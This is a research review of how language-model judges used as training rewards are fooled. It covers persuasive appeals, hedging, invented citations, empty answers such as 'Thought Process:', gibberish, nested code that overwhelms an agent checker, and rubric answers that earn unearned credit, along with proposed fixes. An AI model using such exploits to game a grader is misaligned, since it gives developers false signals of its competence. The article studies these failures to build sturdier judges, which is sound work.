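The most detailed test of persuasion, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, August 2025), uses mathematics, where tone shouldn't affect the score at all. The researchers took up to 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and all 40 from a sixth, and GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges, from 1-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, without a reference answer. The researchers then added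 persuasive text to the same solutions, using one of seven techniques at a time, and had the judges score them again.

The table covers the four judges the paper examines most closely. It gives the average percentage change in score across the six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Technique | What the added text conveys | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
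| Consistency | The judge gave similar work high marks before | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | The author took trouble and expects fairness in return | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | A judge built for logic should naturally agree | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | The judge is too perceptive to miss the reasoning | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
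| Majority | About 93% of people agree | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | The author worked in difficult circumstances | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, and each did score some solutions higher after some kind of appeal. But their averages for each technique include only the cases in which the score rose. For appeals to the majority, they report an average rise of 1.41%, based on 11 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Over all 24, the average score fell by about 0.7%. GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when solutions claimed an expert's approval.

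A policy trained against GPT-4o could still gain from appeals to consistency and reciprocity. The gains are small, around 0.05 points out of 5, but could be enough to put one answer above otherwise similar answers in its group.

The flawed solutions also scored well without any persuasion. GPT-4o gave them average scores of 2.58 to 3.29, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them 3.88 to 4.40. Some of these scores may have been fair, since the judges also scored clarity and completeness. But lenient scoring of mistakes probably inflated the scores more than the persuasive text did.

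Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to persuasion. It raised the scores that Llama 3.1 70B gave more often than those that Llama 3.1 8B gave. The largest change was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose scores on the 40-question benchmark rose by 53% when solutions claimed an expert's approval. Its scores on the other five benchmarks rose by 2.6% to 5.2%.

Combining two techniques could raise scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by 7.8% on average, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% separately. This was the most effective pair, and the paper gives results for only the top ten of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would raise scores by less.

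Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-14B compare two solutions, A and B, for each of 100 problems. Before they added any persuasion, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. After they added an appeal to consistency to A, it won 42%, B won 40.5%, and 17.5% were ties. A's gain was equivalent to only six problems and came almost entirely from ties, as the simple model would predict.

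Telling the same judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its justification. The experiment compared persuasive solutions with unaltered ones, not with solutions that had a neutral sentence added, so some of the effect may come from the extra text alone.

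### Expressions of certainty and doubt

Developers often want a model to admit when it is unsure. A judge that marks answers down for this would discourage such admissions, even when they are honest and the answers are correct.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty, such as "I am confident", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. Five language-model judges received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and marked that version correct or incorrect. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that they accepted.

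| Judge | Correct answers: plain | Certain | Doubtful | Wrong answers: plain | Certain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

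Sounding certain did not help wrong answers pass. Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers when they sounded certain, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted almost the same number. Doubt had a larger effect, mainly on correct answers. GPT-4o rejected 26.3% of correct answers when they sounded doubtful, compared with 7.3% when they were worded plainly.

A policy judged this way would gain by no longer expressing doubt, but not by adding claims of certainty. If 70% of its answers were correct and GPT-4o judged them at these rates, GPT-4o would accept about 70% of the plain answers but only 55% of the doubtful ones. Some of that difference comes from wrong answers that pass more easily in plain wording. However, the test contains only 156 wrong answers from GPT-4, so with GPT-4o as judge, plain wording gets only about ten more of them accepted.

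Expressions of doubt hardly affected people who judged a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and certain versions and 87.0% on the doubtful ones. This weakens one possible defense of the language-model judges, which is that some of the added phrases come close to withdrawing the answer, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (about a tenth of the expressions of doubt).

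Lee and colleagues also had the judges choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plainly worded and 88.3% when only the correct one expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses over those from GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses. Warning the judges that such phrases could be deceptive, or asking them to reason first, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

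*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, July 2026) later found almost no penalty for hedging when the judge had a reference answer and assessed one answer at a time. The experiment used correct and incorrect answers to 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer had an assertive version and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

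A small pilot had given a very different result, with 95% of the assertive correct answers accepted but only 60% of the hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of the difference to unnatural or ambiguous wording, especially in Hindi, and the penalty disappeared after they rewrote the sentences. Faulty test sentences may have exaggerated the effect of hedging in other experiments too, though the people who checked Lee and colleagues' answers had to change only about 2% of them. The disagreement more likely arose because the later test used milder expressions of doubt and very short answers, which a judge can easily compare with the reference.

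Datta and Baitalik also had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of answers, again with a reference answer:

| Pair of answers | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost always preferred the assertive answer when both were correct, although it could have called a tie. But it hardly ever chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. A policy trained on these choices would probably learn to stop hedging, but confident wording would rarely make its wrong answers beat correct ones. The experiment tested only one judge with one prompt.

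The preference for confidence is also strong in hiring, where judges have no reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave confident interview answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Attempts to correct the bias helped with some models, but in others it persisted or grew. However, an employer might reasonably care how confident a candidate sounds, so this gap is weaker evidence of error than a rejected correct answer would be.

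### Invented references and polished formatting

Research on invented references followed *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues. According to Datta and Baitalik, that paper found that authority and attractive presentation affect both people and language models. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used the same method, adding book citations, web references or quotations from famous people to the texts being judged.

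*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest figures for newer judges. In one test, a language model rewrote false answers to questions about common misconceptions so that each cited an invented study. One answer cites a non-existent 2021 paper as showing that phones die if left to charge past 100%. Other tests used false answers with phrases such as "it is an indisputable fact", or false mathematical solutions with textbook-style headings and equations. The correct answers were plain, casual or hesitant. Judges had to choose the correct answer from each pair without a reference answer or evidence. The table shows their accuracy on 500 pairs per test, first with a standard prompt and then with a warning about the type of bias being tested.

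| Judge | Invented references | Confident wording | Polished formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% → 90.6% | 99.0% → 99.0% | 97.6% → 96.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% → 82.8% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 95.2% → 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% → 74.8% | 92.8% → 96.4% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

Fabricated references were by far the most harmful. Unlike a confident tone, a citation appears to give the judge new information, and a judge that cannot look up the study has no direct way to tell that it doesn't exist. Formatting probably mattered little because the judges could check the arithmetic themselves.

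However, the errors can't all be attributed to the references. Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges chose correctly before the rewriting, and the rewriting changed both answers in each pair. A judge might reject a correct answer because it sounds unsure rather than because the false one cites a study. Some questions are also ambiguous. One asks what link Andrew Wakefield's since-retracted paper on autism "confirmed". The answer marked as false says that Wakefield documented a link with vaccination, which is wrong about vaccines but close to what the paper reported.

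The warnings about references worked better than Hwang and colleagues' instruction to ignore persuasion. They were also more specific, explaining that invented citations and academic jargon do not make an answer correct, and that an answer can be right even if it sounds casual or unsure. Newer judges may also be better at following such instructions. But every answer with a citation in this test was false, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The experiment did not include correct answers with genuine references, which the same warning might lead a judge to reject. Verma's stricter prompt did flag more valid citations.

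Yin and colleagues also had the judge review its choice for bias and then decide again. With polished formatting, this worked better than the warning, raising accuracy to between 95.6% and 98.4%. With invented references it worked less well, correcting only 28 of the 106 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 made with the standard prompt, while the warning corrected 62. In the Wakefield case, the judge identified the paper as fraudulent during the review but kept its original choice because that answer addressed the question more directly. When the review did not name a specific bias to look for, it raised Opus's accuracy on invented references only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

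Other tests confirm that newer judges still have such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (March 2026) examined 12 biases, including authority, assertiveness and formatting, and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) measures how many verdicts change beyond what chance would explain, averaged over twelve tests. The figure was 14.0 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median of five judges from 2026, so the new judges were no steadier than GPT-4o on this measure. However, several of the twelve tests have nothing to do with style, such as one that changes the order in which the judge receives two texts.

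### Collecting quotations before giving a verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, published in May 2026, tested judges that had a source document in front of them. A language model wrote two summaries of each document with the same content in different words. The researchers then made one summary sound more assertive without changing its facts, and asked which was better overall. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they could call a tie. They used three procedures:

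- In the baseline procedure, the judge gives its verdict straight away, with a short explanation.
- In the criteria-guided procedure, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- In the evidence-locked procedure, it first writes notes on those criteria, with exact quotations from the document or the summaries, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary using only the notes, which it may not change, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

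The effect of the assertive tone is the increase in the share of comparisons that the altered summary wins:

$$\text{shift} = \max\left(0,\; p_{\text{assertive}} - p_{\text{original}}\right)$$

If the summary won 45% of comparisons in its original wording and 55% in the assertive version, the shift would be 0.10. Across the five judges, the shifts were:

| Procedure | Shift from assertive tone | Shift from added repetition |
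|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Criteria-guided | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Evidence-locked | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

The problem got worse when the judge considered explicit criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that assertive text scores higher on criteria such as fluency. The locked notes nearly removed the effect, perhaps because the judge had to find passages that justified its scores before it could favour either summary.

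When judges compared the original summaries, they rated 82% to 94% of the pairs as equal under the evidence-locked procedure and almost none under the baseline. A tie is the right answer for two summaries with the same content, but judges who called nearly every pair a tie would also do well on this test. Showing that the locked notes make judges more accurate would require pairs in which only the assertive summary contains a false statement. The paper gives no margins of error.

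### How much of this applies to fact verification

Claim extraction should remove headings, flattery and accounts of effort, as it would remove the phrases that inflated factuality metrics. The results on graded mathematics therefore apply mainly to rewards that score a whole answer at once.

An invented reference is more likely to survive extraction, because "a 2021 paper documented that phones die if charged past 100%" is a factual statement. If the extractor keeps the reference, the verifier has to check whether the paper exists and reports this, as well as whether phones die. A search may find nothing about the paper, and the verdict then depends on how the judge treats missing evidence. If the extractor drops the reference, the judge receives only the claim about phones, and the citation gives no advantage.

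Hedges create the opposite problem when extraction removes them. If "it probably came out in 2007" becomes "it came out in 2007", the policy loses no reward for honestly expressing doubt, but it also gains none for doing so when the year is wrong.

Evidence should limit the effect of whatever style remains, as gold evidence did when Leite and colleagues reworded false claims with distractions or attacks on someone's reputation. But that result came from RoBERTa, an entailment verifier, and a prompted judge could behave differently. In the summary experiment, judges responded to tone even though they had the source document. However, they were choosing the better summary overall, and a confident style can be a legitimate part of good writing. Tone is less relevant when a judge only has to decide whether the evidence gives 2007 or 2010.

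*Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) tested judges that could gather their own evidence. In its leading example, two judges assessed whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert. That judge gave the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. An appeal to authority can therefore outweigh evidence that the judge has already checked. However, the false assessment in this example came from outside the work under review and made the judge reject something correct, whereas a policy would need a claim of authority in its own answer to make the judge accept something false.

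The experiment by Yin and colleagues is closer to that, since it attached invented references to false factual statements and its judges included a strong commercial model. But those judges had no evidence and had to choose one of two answers even if they found neither convincing. A fact verifier is in a similar position when its search fails and its prompt lets it rely on what it learned in training. Wording that makes the search fail could then make an invented reference more effective, because the judge would have no passage contradicting the claim. An experiment could test this by giving the same judge the same false claims, with and without invented references and with good, poor or no search results, and counting how many it accepts.

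## Judge exploits that reinforcement learning has found unprompted

In several training runs published since 2025, policies began to fool a language-model judge without anyone suggesting how, whereas researchers chose the persuasive wording in the experiments on tone and invented references. Some policies wrote answers with no content, and others overwhelmed the judge with gibberish or code. The hardest exploits to notice were plausible answers that earned credit for facts or explanations they didn't contain. The judges in these runs graded mathematics, general questions with reference answers, agents' tasks, or responses against checklists of criteria, but none compared claims with retrieved evidence.

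### Answers that only announce a solution

Zhao, Liu and colleagues report the simplest case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset using REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The policy received a reward of one if the judge accepted its answer and zero if not.

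During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs had moved from the original model's, rose sharply. When the researchers tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were only the words "Thought Process:". Nearly all the rest were similar one-line announcements that a solution would follow. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

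At that rate, a policy gets more reward from announcing a solution than from attempting one on any question it would get right less than nine times in ten. The exploit is probably also easy to find by chance, since the policy only has to stop after the opening line of an ordinary solution.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten answers with no content, including punctuation marks and a blank space, on many judges and five datasets. The table shows how often seven judges accepted "Thought process:" as correct. The mixed-subject dataset includes factual and common-sense questions, so it is the closest of the five to fact-checking.

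| Judge | Mixed subjects | Open-ended reasoning | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad-level problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
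| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 0.5% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted the phrase as an answer to the mixed-subject questions, but GPT-o1 accepted it for a third of the arithmetic problems and Claude 4 Sonnet for a third of the olympiad-level ones. Claude also accepted a blank space as the answer to more than half of the problems in both MATH and AIME. A low false acceptance rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another. All these models have since been replaced, so the rates for current judges could be quite different.

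### Why a judge accepts an empty answer

Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy and resistance, while those with 32 and 72 billion were more easily fooled. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally. If the judge's solution is right, it matches the reference and the judge answers "yes", whatever the policy wrote.

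To test this explanation, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate over the ten contentless answers fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the mixed-subject questions. On the open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also contribute. Leaving out the question isn't always practical, because a judge may need it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

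Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. This reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 51.4% to 5.3% on the mixed-subject questions but increased it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the GSM8K figure rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Claim extraction would discard "Thought process:", so a fact verifier's reward for such an answer would depend on how it scores answers with no claims. A judge that scores the whole answer could make the same mistake as Qwen2.5-72B, particularly if it can already answer the question correctly and the retrieved evidence confirms that answer.

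### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of answers that begin a solution but never finish it. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the problem, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined 180,000 examples. None of the ten test answers appeared in this data.

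The smaller repaired judge had an average false acceptance rate of 0.1% across all ten answers and five datasets, and a worst rate of 2.9%. The larger one averaged 0.8%, with a worst rate of 5.4%. The repair hardly affected ordinary grading. On VerifyBench, a general test of judges that use reference answers, the smaller judge was 94.5% accurate, compared with 95.0% for a model trained without the truncated answers.

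However, most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average false acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false acceptances. This matters because a policy can exploit the judge with a single phrase, and the judge trained without truncated answers still accepted some contentless answers more than 10% of the time.

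Zhao and colleagues did not report a new training run with either repaired judge. They showed that the judges reject ten known kinds of empty answer, and the judges would probably reject similar phrases too. A policy trained against a repaired judge could still find a quite different exploit.

### Symbols and gibberish that pass as mathematics

A second group found answers with no content in a training run that had seemed to be going well for hundreds of steps. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. Hand-written rules first checked each final answer. Such rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones written in an unexpected format, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. The researchers therefore used a small language model to recheck every rejected answer.

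They tried several models in this role, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released and a version trained further on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the further training raised the share of right answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

The further-trained grader was the better of the two, but it did worse in reinforcement learning. To monitor the runs, the researchers regularly sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade them against the references. The training reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed close for about 450 iterations. The training reward then rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply, and accuracy on separate mathematics tests collapsed. The policy had begun to submit either a single character, such as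 an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

GPT-4o is an imperfect outside grader, given how often it accepted empty answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, though it agreed closely with two human annotators on ordinary answers. If it also accepted some of the gibberish, the gap between reward and correctness was wider than measured.

The best version of the policy from this run, saved before the collapse, averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the rules alone gave 55.0%, and training with the original small model as the second grader gave 57.3%. The exploit also appeared on a second mathematics dataset, where the reward and GPT-4o's assessment diverged after about 400 steps, and on a dataset that includes physics and finance, where they diverged after about 200. In the latter run, the policy's best score on a graduate-level science test was 35.9%,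 below the 36.4% it scored before training. Training with the rules alone had raised that score to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the graders directly with symbols, gibberish and other manipulations. Qwen2.5-72B, which had accepted many empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, accepted symbols only 0.4% of the time. The prompt may explain the difference. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues gave graders without special training a prompt that left out the question and told the model to reject nonsense. If they used the same prompt in these tests, the low rate fits the earlier finding that removing the question helps.

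To fix this, the researchers replaced the second grader with xVerify-3B, which another group had trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes a grader easier to exploit, because a misleading answer can steer the explanation, which then steers the verdict. In a run with xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Accuracy on one olympiad-level test was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550, well after the earlier run had failed.

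This was a single run with one policy. Having a judge give its verdict without reasoning also isn't enough to protect it, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted most empty answers when Zhao and colleagues told it to output only "yes" or "no". The training xVerify received as a grader probably mattered too.

### Code that overwhelms a judge of agents

Gibberish can work on a judge because the judge has no good way to read it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that used more structured text. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which AI agents do errands on a simulated smartphone, with apps for email, contacts, chats and a calendar. Its automatic checker compares the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a correct human-written sequence, and ignores how the agent looks things up. Exact rules check items such as an email's identifier, while a language-model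 judge decides whether free text matches the expected text.

The researchers used this checker as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the benchmark's search tasks, an agent gathers information from several apps and then sends the user one message with the answer. That message is the only action to check, so the reward depends almost entirely on the language-model judge.

The agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code in its message. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. Its message opens like a normal reply, with a promise to report what the agent found, but has nested conditions that look like instructions for counting the events where the name should be. The judge accepted the message even though it never names anyone. Froger and colleagues attribute the false acceptances to the code overwhelming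 the judge. The normal opening may also have helped, as it did in the answers that only announced a solution.

They repaired the checker by adding a judgement, the same for every task, of the message's style. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They don't name the policy or report how often the exploit succeeded, so it is unclear how large the problem was or how strong the repair is.

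On 450 agent runs that people had labelled by hand, the full checker was right 99% of the time when it reported success, compared with 53% for a language model that judged the whole run in one go. But those runs came from agents working on the benchmark, so the comparison does not test what exploits a policy might find after many steps of training against the new checker.

A style check is well suited to catching this exploit because no normal message to a user looks like a page of nested code. It would help little against a false sentence in ordinary prose. An answer that a person would also read as a serious attempt is a more relevant danger for a fact verifier.

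### Answers that satisfy part of a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) reports plausible answers of this kind. Rubric-based training is for open-ended questions, where no single reference answer is enough. Each question has a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

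The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not influence training. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

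Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. A new credit counted as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Their measure is the weighted share of new credits that were wrong:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,N_k^{(t)}\,J_k^{(t)}}{\sum_{k} w_k\,N_k^{(t)}}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at step *t* but did not at the previous check, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sum runs over all criteria for 300 test questions.

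| Subject and training judge | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers from policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

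The starting figure of 39% mostly reflects GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes, since training had barely begun. Part of the rise could come from a slowdown in real progress. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and deserved credits then fall from 61 to 21 while wrong ones stay at 39, the wrong share rises to 39 out of 60, or 65%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that the volume of exploitation also grew during training.

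The policy improved under the weak judge at first. The panel's average score for the policy's medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline.

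### What earned the wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models classify the reason for each:

- **Only part of the criterion was met (36.0%).** An answer might say that plasma volume rises in pregnancy but omit the comparison with red cells. Or it might give two examples where the criterion required three.
- **The judge filled in something the answer never stated (34.6%).** For example, the answer recommended a treatment, and the judge also gave credit for an explanation that wasn't there.
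- **The answer was close, but not close enough (29.4%).** It covered the right topic without making the required statement, or it made a statement about a related but different concept.

The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both subjects and both judges, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge. The judges made the first error more than any other, even though the grading prompt told them to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied all of it.

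These answers contain relevant medicine and science, and no single phrase reveals the exploit, as "Thought process:" or a stray brace would. Some of the credit counted as wrong may also have been deserved. On a separate set of answers graded by experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on agreement with the experts (macro-F1), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 for medicine and 75 for science. The panel was therefore only a modestly better grader. The researchers also ran each combination of judge and subject only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the pattern.

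The errors resemble those of the judges that accepted a legal citation because the page was on the right topic. In rubric grading, however, the criterion is fixed and the policy writes the text that is supposed to support it, so it can add material until something looks close enough. In fact-checking, the policy writes the claim and the supporting text comes from elsewhere. To exploit the same weakness, the policy would have to write claims that go slightly beyond the evidence, such as a true description of a film with a wrong year added.

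A stronger judge gave wrong credit less often but didn't guarantee better answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Comparing answers without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85) and overall quality (3.89 against 4.91). About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The lower ratings may be partly due to the panel's instructions to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one.

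### Noticing an exploit without a stronger judge

Contentless answers are easy to spot by reading a few of them, or by plotting their length. Plausible ones are not, and three frontier models are an expensive way to check every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tried a signal that needs no outside judge. At each check, they had the policy write answers with the rubric included in its instructions. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric and without it:

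$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

The logarithms are averages per token, so long answers don't dominate. The result is normally negative. A value near zero means the policy already tends to write what it would write if it were given the criteria, which is the goal of training.

With the weak judge, this value peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop. It doesn't identify which credits were wrong. It also requires a written list of what a good answer contains, which a reward that only checks whether claims are true doesn't have.

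### Confidence, authority and formatting under training

There is less evidence that training itself makes policies more confident, authoritative or elaborately formatted. The closest case, cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, comes from *AdvancedIF*, a 2025 study of instruction-following by He and colleagues. Policies trained on rubrics in that study produced wordy evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the judge. *AdvancedIF* proposes extra criteria that penalise such text. These self-evaluations resemble the claims of expert approval that researchers had added to flawed mathematics, but they arose in training.

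Standard cautions, such as advice to see a doctor, also became more common in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain of any category, while the share for style and clarity rose only from 54% to 60%. The rubric gave credit for these features, so their increase shows that the policy optimized the reward, not that the judge had a hidden bias toward them.

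*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) measured a growing gap between approval and correctness when the judge had no reference answer. In one experiment, a Gemma-3-12B policy solved school arithmetic problems and received its reward from a self-judge. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed between 23% and 25%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly. Solutions from two of the runs with inflated pass rates also fooled a different model, Qwen3-4B, whose false acceptance rate rose from 34.5% to more than 60%. These figures don't show which features of the solutions persuaded the judges, so the effect can't be attributed to a confident tone or to formatting.

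In the same experiment, false acceptances stayed at about 0.5% when the reward came from a Qwen3-4B verifier that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. This reward did not make the policy more accurate on average, but it removed the false appearance of progress. A fact verifier could similarly use the evidence to work out when *Reign Over Me* came out before reading the claim that it came out in 2010. The wording of the claim could then affect only the final comparison. This method would be harder to apply to claims that do not answer a clear question.

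Agreement between two judges does not prove improvement either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring showed severe reward hacking. When the training judges were reasoning models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave the policies steadily higher scores. These scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. The policies may have learned to write better answers or found a style that both kinds of judge score highly. The scores alone don't show which, and the arithmetic experiment shows that an exploit can carry over from one model to another.

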